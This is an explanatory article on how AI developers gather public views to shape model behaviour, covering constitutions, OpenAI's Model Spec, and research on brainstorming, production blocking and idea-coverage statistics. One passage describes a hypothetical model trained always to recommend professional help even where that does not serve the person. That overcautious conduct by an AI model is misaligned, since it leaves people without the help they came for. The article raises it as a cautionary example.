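# Group Methods for Collecting Public Views on How AI Systems Should Behave

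## What is collected from the public, and the main ways of collecting it

Companies that build AI systems have to decide how those systems should behave, for example which requests a chatbot should refuse and how it should handle a contested political question. Employees make most of these decisions, but since 2023 some developers have also put such questions to groups of ordinary people, as public bodies have done for decades with other technologies. The answers depend a good deal on whether people write alone, talk together in person or vote on a website, because each method produces a different kind of material.

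The raw material is the norm statement, a single sentence in which a participant says what an AI system should or should not do. Some well-known examples come from an experiment of 2023, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and an organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic condensed the results into 75 principles. The published list, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, includes these four, each of which opens with the words "Choose the response that":

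- is most understanding towards people with disabilities, and most "adaptable, accessible, and flexible" to them
- "most provides balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation"
- "most encourages the user to look to other sources", or not to rely on the chatbot alone
- "most respects human autonomy"

The stiff opening comes from the training method. A participant would be more likely to write the principle about disabilities in plain speech, saying that an AI system should adapt to people who have them.

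Other entries give a developer less to work with. Some ask for the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "least scary". At least four ask, in slightly different words, for truthful or factual answers. One favours conversation "without filter", while another a few lines away asks for no hate speech. A long list can therefore repeat itself and contain conflicting views. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, Nelson (2026) makes a related complaint about lists of AI ethics principles: nobody objects to fairness as a general idea, but fierce arguments start once people have to say what it requires in a particular case.

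### Where the statements go

When a developer adopts a statement, it goes into a constitution or a model specification. A constitution here means written principles or values that the developer uses directly in training. A model specification describes the model's intended behaviour. Staff train the model towards it and test against it, and outsiders can read and criticise it. In practice the two overlap.

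Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes Constitutional AI as the company's method for getting language models to follow high-level written principles. In the original version of the method, a model is given a principle and two answers to the same request, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Many such choices supply the reward signal for training. This is why the principles are worded to begin "Choose the response that". Once Anthropic's staff had put a public statement into this form, they could use it in training with little further change. In 2023, Anthropic trained an experimental model on the 75 public principles.

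That direct route narrowed in January 2026, when Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanatory document that retains a few fixed prohibitions. Anthropic argues in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that a model will handle unforeseen situations better if it understands why its developers want a behaviour. Claude models now use the constitution to produce several kinds of training material, including conversations in which it might be relevant and rankings of possible responses.

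Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even where that does not serve the person. The model may learn a broader and worse lesson, that it is the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps anyone. A well-meaning member of the public could easily write a rule like this. If Anthropic is right about how training generalises, it is safer to treat a one-sentence norm as evidence of what people care about than to use it as an instruction to a model.

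By Anthropic's own account, the public has had only a small part in its new constitution. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic employee, wrote most of it, and the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Anthropic has since held dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and it writes in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it hopes these might inform the constitution's content. These consultations were with learned people rather than the general public.

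In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri finds this hard to excuse. He points out that the 2023 experiment had shown public input to be feasible, and that the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. Anthropic then published a 79-page constitution that, he writes, makes no reference to the experiment and uses none of its lessons. The second claim is harder to check than the first, because Anthropic does now want Claude to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them and to draw on a full range of viewpoints. Both aims resemble the public principles on autonomy and balance. But Anthropic has not traced any part of the new document to the participants' statements, so readers can't tell whether the public influenced it or the resemblance is a coincidence.

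OpenAI gives the public a clearer way to influence its Model Spec, first released in 2024. It writes the document mainly for human readers, so that they can tell whether a given behaviour is intended or a fault. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text, and many past changes began with public feedback. Some of that feedback comes from a research programme called collective alignment. In the round described in *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers and explained their rankings, and OpenAI turned the points of disagreement into proposed wording. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted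 the participants, because they never saw the final proposals.

OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, mainly to address teenagers and how models should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October the company reorganised all of it around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also invited the public to comment on these values and the trade-offs between them, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported. Such an invitation reaches people who already follow the subject, and they are commenting on the drafters' categories rather than their own.

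In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new version as still a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. If he is right, a norm statement fits the Model Spec more naturally. At both companies, though, such statements now reach the model through drafters, who weigh them against other things and write their own text. A consideration that nobody at the company had thought of is probably more useful to a drafter than a request for honesty that many others have already made.

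### Generating, discussing and choosing

Variety matters at the collection stage mainly because later steps mostly remove or merge statements. Voters can vote only on the statements they are shown, editors combine those that survive, and training uses the edited result. In its comparison of the two lists, Anthropic gives the principle on disabilities as one with no close match among the 58 principles it had written itself. If nobody had submitted that idea, voting could not have added it. The 2025 OpenAI exercise had a similar limit because staff chose the prompts, and OpenAI acknowledges that this choice shaped the feedback. A concern that none of the prompts touched on was unlikely to surface. Both examples concern coverage, the technical term for the share of a population's views that a collection captures.

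Organisers want more than coverage, and much confusion comes from treating generating, discussing and choosing as one job. Generating means getting people to write or speak statements, and it goes well when many different views come out. Discussing means that participants explain what they meant, hear reasons they had not considered and perhaps change their minds. Choosing means cutting the pool of statements to a short list that the group, or the wider public, can support.

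A method can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Conversation is a natural way to find out why someone wants a chatbot to refuse medical questions, but it is a slow way to gather statements because only one person can speak at a time. Groups also lose ideas while their members wait for a turn, which psychologists call production blocking. A vote can sort hundreds of statements but cannot add new ones. A questionnaire gathers everybody's first thoughts but doesn't help people develop them. An organiser who wants to do all three jobs will usually have to combine methods, and the order matters because people who have already heard the group's favourite answer are influenced by it when they write their own.

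### The methods

In an interacting group, people generate ideas by talking together, one at a time. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, made the format famous as brainstorming. He told members to aim for quantity, welcome wild ideas, improve or combine the ideas of others and criticise nothing. In 1957 he claimed that under these rules "the average person can think up twice as many ideas" in a group as alone (quoted in Diehl and Stroebe, 1987, *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*).

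To test the claim one needs a fair comparison. Four people talking will normally produce more than one person working alone, but that shows only that four heads hold more than one. The psychologists Taylor, Berry and Block solved the problem in 1958 with what researchers call a nominal group: people who work alone, and whose ideas the researcher afterwards pools into one list without duplicates. If *A*₁ to *A*₄ are the sets of ideas that four separate people produce, the score of the nominal group is the size of their union:

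*N* = |*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ *A*₃ ∪ *A*₄|

Suppose the four write 6, 5, 7 and 4 ideas, and 5 of the 22 are repeats. Then *N* is 17, the number one would expect from four people if talking neither helped nor hindered them. An interacting group of four therefore has to produce more than 17 different ideas before anyone can credit the conversation with helping.

In the 1958 experiment, participants brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The nominal groups, whose members worked alone, produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked, roughly the reverse of what Osborn had promised. In 1987 Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other 4, all with groups of two, found no difference. These experiments studied only how people generate ideas, and mostly measured how many. They do not show whether talking improves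 understanding or helps a group choose, and counting brainstormed ideas differs from counting moral views.

The Nominal Group Technique (NGT) differs from a nominal group, despite the similar name. Members of a nominal group never meet and may not know that the others exist; the researcher simply pools their ideas into one list. In NGT, participants meet with a facilitator and follow a fixed order of steps. They first write down ideas in silence, then read them out one at a time in a round-robin while the facilitator records them, then clarify what the entries mean, and finally vote in private. The silent writing preserves the advantage of working alone, and the later steps add some discussion and a choice among the ideas, which a nominal group lacks.

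Delphi also combines the jobs, but its participants do not meet. They answer in writing, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, and the participants respond again, for two or more rounds. Any discussion passes through these summaries, so the results depend a good deal on how faithfully the organisers write them.

The individual survey is the simplest method. Each person answers the same questions separately, on a form or to an interviewer, without learning the others' answers. If the questions are open and the organisers pool the answers, the respondents are in effect a large nominal group. A survey that offers only fixed options measures support for statements that someone else has written. Nelson regards opinion polls as necessary but limited, because they record views at one moment, when those views may change quickly as people learn more about a technology, and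 do nothing to help people engage with one another.

Online vote-and-write platforms let participants vote on other people's statements and add their own in the same session. The best known is Polis, an open-source system that also sorts voters into opinion groups by their votes. Anthropic used it for its 2023 collection. Organisers usually start the pool with a few statements of their own, known as seed statements. Large numbers of people can then write and vote at the same time, with little or no direct conversation, and most read other people's statements before writing any.

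In a deliberative forum, participants learn about the subject, often from experts, discuss it with their peers in person or online, and take time to work out their priorities and reasons. Nelson argues that positions people reach this way shift less than poll answers do, and that a forum lets citizens and researchers discover priorities together. Because a forum takes hours or days of each participant's time, it usually includes far fewer people than a survey on the same budget.

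## How to measure the variety of a set of statements

An organiser who collects statements both in a deliberative forum and on an online form may want to know which method produced more varied views. The number of statements is a poor measure of this, because people often express the same view in different words. Anthropic's list, for example, contains repeated requests for truthful answers. The organiser has to count different ideas, which takes judgement.

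### Counting distinct ideas

Coders, the people who sort the material, first split the answers so that each entry holds one idea. "A chatbot should be honest and should never give medical advice" becomes two norm statements. In a transcript they also have to find the statements, and they miss many. Griffin and Hauser (1991), in *The Voice of the Customer*, asked seven analysts, some of them teams, to read 30 interviews about coolers, picnic baskets and similar products. Each analyst found 54% of the customers' needs on average, and the one expert in qualitative research did worse than the engineers. If only one person reads the forum's transcript, the views expressed there may look less varied than they were.

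Two coders then decide, separately, which entries express the same idea. They should not know which method produced an entry, since a coder who expects the forum to do well may be readier to treat two similar forum statements as different. It helps to rewrite spoken remarks as plain sentences first, because the hesitations of speech give the method away. (Merging statements for a final list is a separate decision, with more at stake for the people who wrote them.)

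The coders should report how often they agreed, but the usual figure can mislead. If they reach different decisions on *d* pairs among *n* statements, their agreement is

1 − 2*d* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Diehl and Stroebe reported 99.64% agreement by this formula. But most pairs in any set of statements are obviously different, and each of these counts as an agreement. A hundred statements make 4,950 pairs, so two coders who disagree about 18 of them also score 99.64%, even if only 25 pairs looked at all alike. A stricter measure is the number of pairs that both coders merged divided by the number that at least one of them merged.

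The count also depends on how finely the coders split ideas. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, studied 290 product ideas from students who worked independently. Raters grouped the ideas they considered similar or identical. Kornish and Ulrich then estimated how many different ideas an unlimited number of comparable students would have produced.

| What counts as the same idea | Different ideas among the 290 | Estimated total | Share found |
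|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of raters call the pair identical | 271 | 2,334 | 12% |
| The ideas meet the same fairly specific need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| The ideas belong to the same general category, such as travel | 88 | 103 | 85% |

So the students had found either an eighth of the possible ideas or most of them, depending on the definition. Even a small change in the definition alters the count, which fell from 271 to 252 when only half the raters had to judge two ideas identical. Coders should therefore choose the level of detail before they see any results, apply it to both methods, and preferably report both a fine and a coarse count.

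Another difficulty is that raters may match A with B and B with C although A and C have little in common. In the product data, a chain of such matches linked a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. Kornish and Ulrich therefore treated a set of ideas as one idea only if every member matched every other.

### What makes a comparison fair

Griffin and Hauser also compared eight two-hour focus groups with nine one-hour individual interviews about office equipment. Together, these produced 230 customer needs. On average, one focus group yielded 50% of them, one interview 33%, and two interviews 51%. A focus group therefore yielded more needs than a single interview, but about as many per hour of the interviewer's time. Interviews yielded far more per participant, since two people matched a group that would typically contain six to eight.

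A test of whether conversation itself helps should hold the number of people and the time per person constant, as experiments with nominal groups do. An organiser with a fixed budget has more reason to compare methods by cost. *Evaluating Bang for the Buck* (Namey, Guest and colleagues, 2016) compared 40 interviews with 40 focus groups, all with African American men in North Carolina, about how they seek health care. Reaching 90% of the themes took a median of 16 interviews or 5 focus groups, which meant about 40 people. The interviews took longer but cost 20–36% less at the median.

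Such results depend on which costs are counted. According to NEC Spotlight's *How Many Interviews Does It Take to Assess A Project?* (2016), Namey and colleagues counted the interviewer's time, payments to participants and transcription, but not room hire or refreshments. In *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online*, a later study of American women who had recently been pregnant, a video focus group cost $732 more than an in-person one. When the researchers added estimated travel costs, the in-person group cost more.

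Collections of different sizes also need to be compared at the same size. If the form produced 300 statements and the forum 120, the organiser can draw 120 at random from the 300, count the different ideas, and repeat the draw many times to get an average. Griffin and Hauser similarly tried 70,000 random orderings of their 30 customers and found that 20 customers supplied over 90% of the needs that all 30 did. Both methods must also use the same question, because a narrower question can draw more repeats. Kornish and Ulrich's narrowest brief, on technology for university classrooms, drew noticeably more than their four broader ones.

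### Estimating what nobody mentioned

Two collections may contain equally many ideas and still differ in how much they missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and their methods work from the rarest finds. Let *n* be the number of mentions, *S* the number of different ideas, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the numbers of ideas that came up exactly once and exactly twice. Good-Turing coverage is

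*C* = 1 − *f*₁/*n*

The chance that a randomly chosen mention expresses an idea found nowhere else in the set is *f*₁/*n*, and the next mention collected has about the same chance of expressing a new idea.

The Chao1 estimate of the total number of different ideas, seen and unseen, is

*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

In an invented example, participants make 200 mentions of 60 different ideas, of which 30 come up once and 10 twice. Good-Turing coverage is 1 − 30/200, or 0.85. The estimated total is 60 + 900/20, or 105 ideas, so about 45 are missing. The collection has only 57% of the estimated ideas (60 of 105), but coverage is higher because it weights each idea by how often people voice it. The missing 45 would together make up only about 15% of what people say, which might satisfy a developer interested in common concerns but should not satisfy somebody looking for minority views.

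*Deriving the Chao1 estimator for species richness* starts from the chance of missing a single species, or in this case a single idea. If an idea accounts for a share *p* of everything people would say, a random sample of *n* mentions misses it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities over all ideas gives the expected number missed, *f*₀. The shares are unknown, but they also determine the expected values of *f*₁ and *f*₂, the numbers of ideas mentioned exactly once and exactly twice. For large samples, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that *f*₁² is at most about 2*f*₀*f*₂, so *f*₀ is at least about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). Chao1 is therefore a lower bound. *Improved nonparametric lower bound of species richness* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) argues that when many species are almost undetectable, an accurate lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate best guess.

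When each participant offers several ideas, it is better to count how many people mention an idea than how many times it appears. Griffin and Hauser's 30 interviews about food carriers yielded 220 needs, of which 38 came from only one customer and 43 from exactly two. The formula gives a total of about 237 needs, so the interviews found 93% of them. Griffin and Hauser estimated 90% with a different statistical model.

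Both estimates assume that mentions are independent random draws from one population and that the coders have correctly merged mentions of the same idea. A few merging decisions can change the estimate substantially. If the coders in the invented example decide that ten of the ideas mentioned once are really five pairs, *f*₁ falls to 20 and *f*₂ rises to 15, which removes most of the estimated missing ideas and lowers the estimated total from 105 to 68.

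Group discussion breaks the independence assumption. Suppose the same participants talk together, and for ten of the ideas mentioned once, somebody adds "yes, I think so too". Then *f*₁ and *f*₂ are both 20, and Chao1 gives 70. The estimated number of missing ideas falls from 45 to 10, though nobody has contributed anything new. Discussion can also make the estimate too high, because people who agree with a remark often say nothing, which makes common views look rare. Researchers can treat each group as a single observation, but a handful of groups is too few for a useful estimate.

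Even if the answers are independent, the estimates apply only to people like those who took part. If no deaf people took part, neither formula can show which of their concerns are missing.

### Saturation

Researchers who conduct interviews more often rely on saturation, the point where further interviews bring little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the term to Glaser and Strauss, who used it in 1967 for the point where a theory being developed stops changing. The term is now used more loosely, and *Saturation in qualitative research* distinguishes four versions. A common test is to divide the number of new themes in the latest few interviews by the number in an initial set, and researchers usually stop when the result is 5% or less. Saturation can come very early, as in *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study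 of Australian aged-care homes in which new themes from family carers fell from 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth.

Comparing methods by how soon they reach saturation can favour the worse method, because a method that stops people early also saturates early. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic. It took a median of 75 people before the next person would add less than one new item. When Weller and colleagues kept only each person's first three answers, the median fell to 16, but the lists were much poorer. For example, when the topic was scary things, the first ten people named 102 different things in their full lists but only 18 in their first three answers.

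The topic also makes a large difference. Thirty-three people named 62 fruits out of an estimated 73. Thirty-six people named 151 qualities of a good team leader out of an estimated 1,165, though that estimate has a very wide margin of error. Norm statements about AI are probably closer to the leadership qualities, since they concern good conduct and have no agreed list of names.

Small samples capture common views. Full lists from ten people contained about 95% of the items that at least a fifth of a larger sample mentioned. Using simulations, *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) found that the sample size needed depends more on how likely people are to voice an idea than on how many ideas exist. A 95% chance of hearing a view at least once requires 14 interviews if one person in five would voice it, and 149 if one in fifty would.

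### What a count leaves out

Sixty ideas spread evenly over ten topics are more varied than sixty ideas that nearly all concern privacy. One can measure this variety by squaring each topic's share of the ideas, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the sum. Ten topics with equal shares score 10. If 51 of the 60 ideas concern privacy and nine other topics have one each, the score is about 1.4.

A count by topic can also hide disagreement. A coder may file "refuse medical questions" and "answer medical questions" together under medicine, although a developer most needs to know that people disagree. In the study of recently pregnant women, focus groups met in person, by video, in a live text chat or on a message board, and the number of themes ranged only from 75 to 80 across the formats. But when the groups discussed how the Zika virus affected their views about abortion, somebody dissented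 in five of the six chat groups and five of the six message-board groups, compared with three of the six video groups and only one of the in-person groups. The numbers are small and the coders knew which format they were reading, but a theme count alone would have missed the difference. Coders should therefore record the position a statement takes as well as its subject.

Organisers can also measure what each demographic group contributes by removing its statements from the pool and counting the ideas that disappear, provided that they compare groups of similar size. A low count may mean that the group shares everyone else's views, or that too few of its members took part. NEC Spotlight points out that the interview numbers from Namey and colleagues apply to one population at a time, so two populations need two full samples.

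Software can measure variety faster than human raters can. Kornish and Ulrich calculated that rating all the pairs in their five sets of ideas by hand would have taken 2,500 hours. A text-embedding model turns each statement into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the average distance between statements is the variety score. But sentences with opposite meanings often lie close together because they share most of their words, while differences in style or language can place equivalent sentences far apart. The average is also a poor guide to the number of ideas. If a set contains 50 copies each of two statements at distance 1, the average distance is about 0.5, which is higher than for a hundred different statements that all lie 0.4 apart. Embeddings are safer for finding likely duplicates for coders to check.

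### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

Organisers often ask participants afterwards how the session went, but good ratings are not reliable evidence of a rich collection. In brainstorming, members of groups are more satisfied with their performance than people who work alone, although they produce fewer ideas (Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, 2006). *The illusion of group productivity* attributes this partly to failures that people in groups do not notice. Someone alone who can't think of anything is painfully aware of it, whereas in a group another person is usually talking. The effect disappeared when group members had to think of ideas for different projects, according to *Why do we still believe in group brainstorming?* (Jarrett, 2006).

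Jourden and Heath (1993), in *The Group Performance Illusion*, had business students invent products for 3M, alone or in groups of two or four, and then rank their own performance against others who had worked in the same way. The rankings were related to actual performance only among students who worked alone, and the correlation was moderate (0.39). The share of students who believed that a group talking together would produce more ideas than the same number of people working separately rose from 65% before the experiment to 78% afterwards.

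Ratings can also differ between groups whose statements are similarly varied. The women in the video focus groups gave lower ratings on several questions than those who met in person or took part by typing, but their groups raised much the same themes.

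## Why people who must speak in turn produce fewer ideas

Talking reduced the number of ideas in 18 of the 22 experiments on Diehl and Stroebe's list, and the four exceptions were among the five experiments with pairs. Waiting might explain the losses in larger groups, since a member of a pair has only one other person to wait for. But pairs may also do better because each person has a smaller audience and less chance to leave the work to somebody else.

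Psychologists therefore had three candidate explanations: production blocking, evaluation apprehension and free riding. Evaluation apprehension means holding ideas back for fear of being judged, which people might do even though Osborn's rules forbid criticism. Free riding means contributing less because everyone's contributions will be pooled. The cause matters to anyone who collects norm statements, because the remedies differ. Anonymity might help people who fear judgement, and recording who said what might discourage free riders, but neither would shorten the wait for a turn.

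### Free riding

Some earlier evidence suggested that people free ride when they generate ideas. In a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty, participants wrote uses for an object on cards and dropped them into a common box, so nobody could tell who had written which. They produced more ideas when they believed each member had a different object than when they believed everyone had the same one. People apparently try less hard when somebody else may supply the same idea. But Harkins and Petty did not compare interacting groups with nominal groups, so they could not say how much of the gap between the two is due to free riding.

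Diehl and Stroebe made that comparison in their first experiment. They asked 48 boys aged 15 to 17, from a school in Tübingen, how to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". The boys had 15 minutes and worked either alone or in groups of four. In each setting, half expected the researchers to assess each person's ideas separately, and half expected them to assess the pooled ideas of four people. If free riding caused the gap, separate assessment should have closed it.

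| | Pooled assessment | Separate assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting groups | 23.66 ideas | 32.33 ideas |
| Nominal groups | 64.66 ideas | 84.33 ideas |

Separate assessment raised output by about a third, whether people worked together or alone, so some free riding probably did occur. But the interacting groups under separate assessment, whose members had the least reason to free ride, still produced only half as many ideas as the nominal groups under pooled assessment, whose members had the most. Working together or alone accounted for 83% of the variance in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment for 8%.

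The interacting groups' ideas were also no better on average. Judges rated the ideas for originality and feasibility. Under separate assessment, the nominal groups had about 13 good ideas each, compared with 3 for the interacting groups.

Diehl and Stroebe suggest that free riding matters little here because suggesting an idea takes hardly any effort, and the boys had to stay for the full 15 minutes anyway. People slack off much more when they pull on a rope together. Free riding may matter somewhat more when organisers ask for carefully worded norm statements, which take more effort than a passing suggestion.

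### Fear of being judged

Earlier findings on evaluation apprehension conflicted. In 1969 Collaros and Anderson told some group members that everyone else in the group had experience of such sessions. These people produced fewer ideas and reported feeling more inhibited. But in 1980 Maginn and Harris told people working alone that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and it made no significant difference. Diehl and Stroebe wondered whether the topics had been too harmless, since people risked little by giving a silly answer to a question such as what would happen if everybody had an extra thumb on each hand.

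Their second experiment used more awkward topics. Thirty-six male psychology students worked alone, each on two topics. Some suggested ways to improve television entertainment and life in the suburbs, which were uncontroversial topics. The others suggested ways to reduce the number of guest workers and to increase economic growth, aims that most students at the university opposed. For each pair of topics, a third of the students believed that judges were listening behind a mirror, a third believed that psychology classes would watch them on video, and a third expected no evaluation.

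Averaged over the four topics, students produced about 47 ideas per topic when they expected no evaluation and about 26 when they expected an audience of either judges or fellow students. The researchers were surprised that the drop was not significantly larger for the controversial topics. Even on television entertainment, the average fell from 45 ideas to 28 with fellow students as the audience and to 22 with judges. With only six students in each condition, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between kinds of topic.

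This shows that fear of judgement can make people who work alone hold back ideas, but not that it explains why groups do worse. To test that, Diehl and Stroebe ran a third experiment with 64 students, varying evaluation both for groups and for people working alone. They reasoned that if group members are already nervous about one another, outside judges should have little effect on them but should make people working alone produce far fewer ideas.

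| | Pooled assessment, no outside evaluation | Pooled assessment, outside evaluation | Separate assessment, no outside evaluation | Separate assessment, outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting groups | 34.50 | 36.00 | 52.50 | 40.00 |
| Nominal groups | 82.00 | 78.00 | 102.00 | 66.00 |

Outside evaluation had an effect only when people expected to be assessed separately. Nominal groups then produced 36 fewer ideas and interacting groups 12.5 fewer. Nominal groups were predicted to lose more, but the difference between the two losses was not significant. With two groups in each condition, it would have had to be very large to reach significance. The gap between nominal and interacting groups was much clearer, since even the worst result for nominal groups, 66 ideas, was better than the best result for interacting groups.

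The table also shows that, without outside evaluation, nominal groups produced more ideas when the researchers assessed each person separately (102 against 82), but with outside evaluation they produced fewer (66 against 78). Putting names on statements may therefore encourage effort in a relaxed setting but discourage contributions when people expect someone to judge them.

### Testing the wait itself

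Nobody can remove blocking from an ordinary conversation, since people who all talk at once can't hear one another. In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe instead imposed it on students sitting alone in separate rooms. Each room had a microphone and a display of four lights, one for each member of the "group". When a student spoke, a sensor switched on that student's light in every room, and it went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. In two of the conditions, students could speak only when no one else's light was on.

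The topic was how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Sixty students took part in five conditions, which gave three groups of four in each.

| Condition | Waited for a turn | Heard the others | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.67 |
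| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | No | No | 102.67 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106.00 |

The students in separate rooms with earphones did no better than the ordinary groups, so sitting face to face does not explain why groups produce fewer ideas. Removing the earphones did not help significantly either. The students without earphones could not be distracted by other people's ideas and had no reason to fear what the others would think of theirs, yet they produced fewer than half as many ideas as students who worked freely. This is evidence against both distraction and evaluation apprehension as the main cause.

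The most important comparison is between the two conditions without earphones, which used the same rooms and equipment. Output more than doubled, from 45.67 to 102.67, when students could ignore the lights. Students who ignored the lights did about as well as students who had none, so the lights themselves were not a distraction. Whether people had to wait accounted for 96% of the variance between the five conditions.

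Three groups per condition is a very small sample. If one group happens to produce 30 extra ideas, the average for its condition rises by 10. The gap of 18 ideas between the ordinary groups and the groups with earphones was not significant, but a larger experiment might have found a real difference. The difference between waiting and not waiting is easier to trust because it was larger, at about 58 ideas, and appeared in every comparison.

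The crucial comparison is also flawed because Diehl and Stroebe told students who had to obey the lights that they were simulating a group discussion, but told students who could ignore the lights that they were working as individuals. These descriptions may explain some of the difference in the number of ideas. Everyone also expected to be assessed separately, so the experiment did not vary the incentive to free ride and cannot show that free riding has no effect.

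*The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (Osten, 1992), a master's thesis at Purdue University, describes a later and much larger experiment on blocking and outside evaluation, with 171 psychology students in groups of three. Groups with little blocking produced significantly more ideas than groups with a lot of it. Outside evaluation had no significant harmful effect.

### What waiting does to thinking

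People in groups had time to voice more ideas but did not use it, which suggests that blocking is not simply a shortage of time. Four people who share 15 minutes do have less than four minutes each, while a person alone has all 15. But in the fourth experiment, people in the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the time, leaving about four minutes of silence. In the first experiment, groups had voiced over 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 minutes.

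Diehl and Stroebe suggested two explanations. The first is that a person alone feels obliged to fill the silence, whereas a person in a group can relax and let others talk. The second is that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so they may not be able to develop a new idea while holding on to one they are waiting to say. A 1974 experiment by Street gives some support to the second explanation, because groups of three produced more ideas when members each wrote down their own than when they dictated them to a recorder.

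In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003) tested more directly how waiting affects thought. In three experiments, people worked alone at computer terminals that imposed delays like those in a conversation. Long delays disrupted the organisation of people's ideas, and unpredictable delays made their thinking less flexible.

Both effects fit a model called SIAM (search for ideas in associative memory). In this model, as *How the group affects the mind* (2006) explains, people generate ideas through repeated searches with two stages. A person first recalls some relevant knowledge and then uses it to produce ideas. When a search yields nothing, the person starts another or eventually gives up.

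Suppose someone at a meeting about chatbots starts thinking about medicine. She could quickly produce several norm statements: a chatbot should admit when it is unsure about a dose, tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, and not share health information with advertisers. Working alone, she would write down all three, but in the meeting she says the first and then waits while others discuss schools and privacy. By the time she can speak again, she may have lost her train of thought and need to start a new search for ideas.

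According to *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, a review of this research, long waits mainly harm the second stage, in which people turn knowledge into ideas. Unpredictable waits mainly harm the first stage, which takes more effort. That seems plausible, since people find it hard to start thinking about a new subject when they may have to speak at any moment. The review also reports that Diehl and Stroebe's 1991 work again identified blocking as the main cause of the loss.

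For a collection of norm statements, reduced flexibility may be the more serious effect of waiting. If waiting keeps people from turning to new subjects, the collection may miss whole topics, whereas organisers could tolerate having fewer examples of the same concern.

### Why equal turns do not solve the problem

A facilitator may try to make a discussion fairer by going round the table and giving everyone equal time. This can limit dominance, in which a few members do a disproportionate share of the talking, but it does not remove blocking, because people still have to wait for their turn. In a group of eight where each turn lasts 20 seconds, everyone waits 2 minutes and 20 seconds between turns. The students in the experiment with lights did badly because they had to wait, and nothing in the results suggests that talkative members were to blame.

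A fixed order can still be better than open discussion. In 1972 Bouchard required some groups to speak in a set sequence and to say "pass" if they had nothing to add, and these groups produced more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe thought this might be because everybody could see who was contributing, which makes free riding harder. According to SIAM, people may also use the wait better when they know when their turn will come. But they still have to wait, and the wait gets longer with each person who joins.

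Shorter turns help a little for the same reason. Splitting a meeting into pairs probably helps more, since four of the five experiments with pairs found no loss. The more complete remedy is to let everyone contribute at once, either by writing silently before the discussion or by typing on a shared platform. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them.

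*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) follows that advice in its proposal for meetings that use AI, citing the 1987 finding without testing it again. Participants would first work privately with a model, which would then pool their ideas anonymously and group near-duplicates before discussion starts. The proposal also warns that senior people may dominate the discussion, which private writing cannot prevent.

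### How general the loss is

Most of these participants were students who had not worked together before. In *Performance and Perceptions of Brainstormers in an Organizational Setting*, Paulus, Ortega and Larey (1995) studied company employees with considerable training in teamwork, who brainstormed about an issue from their own jobs, either alone or in groups of four. The results were consistent with those from laboratory studies. Training and familiarity with the topic do not seem to remove the loss.

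For groups of four, *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* puts the loss of ideas at about half, in line with the 1958 experiment. Rietzschel's 2005 dissertation on brainstorming, *From Quantity to Quality*, adds that the loss grows with group size. In a 1970 experiment by Bouchard and Hare with groups of five, seven and nine, the gap between interacting groups and nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled, widened as the groups grew. A focus group of eight people would therefore be a poor way to collect as many statements as possible.

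Larger groups bring longer waits, bigger audiences and more opportunity to free ride, so the effect of group size does not show which of these causes the loss. In 1991 the psychologists Mullen, Johnson and Salas combined the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and reached a different conclusion from Diehl and Stroebe. They confirmed that groups lose both quantity and quality, and that the loss is greater in larger groups. The loss was also greater when an experimenter was present, when people spoke their ideas into a recorder instead of writing them, and when members of the nominal groups worked alone rather than silently together in one room. Mullen and his colleagues argued that these patterns fit social explanations such as fear of judgement well, blocking only marginally, and free riding very poorly.

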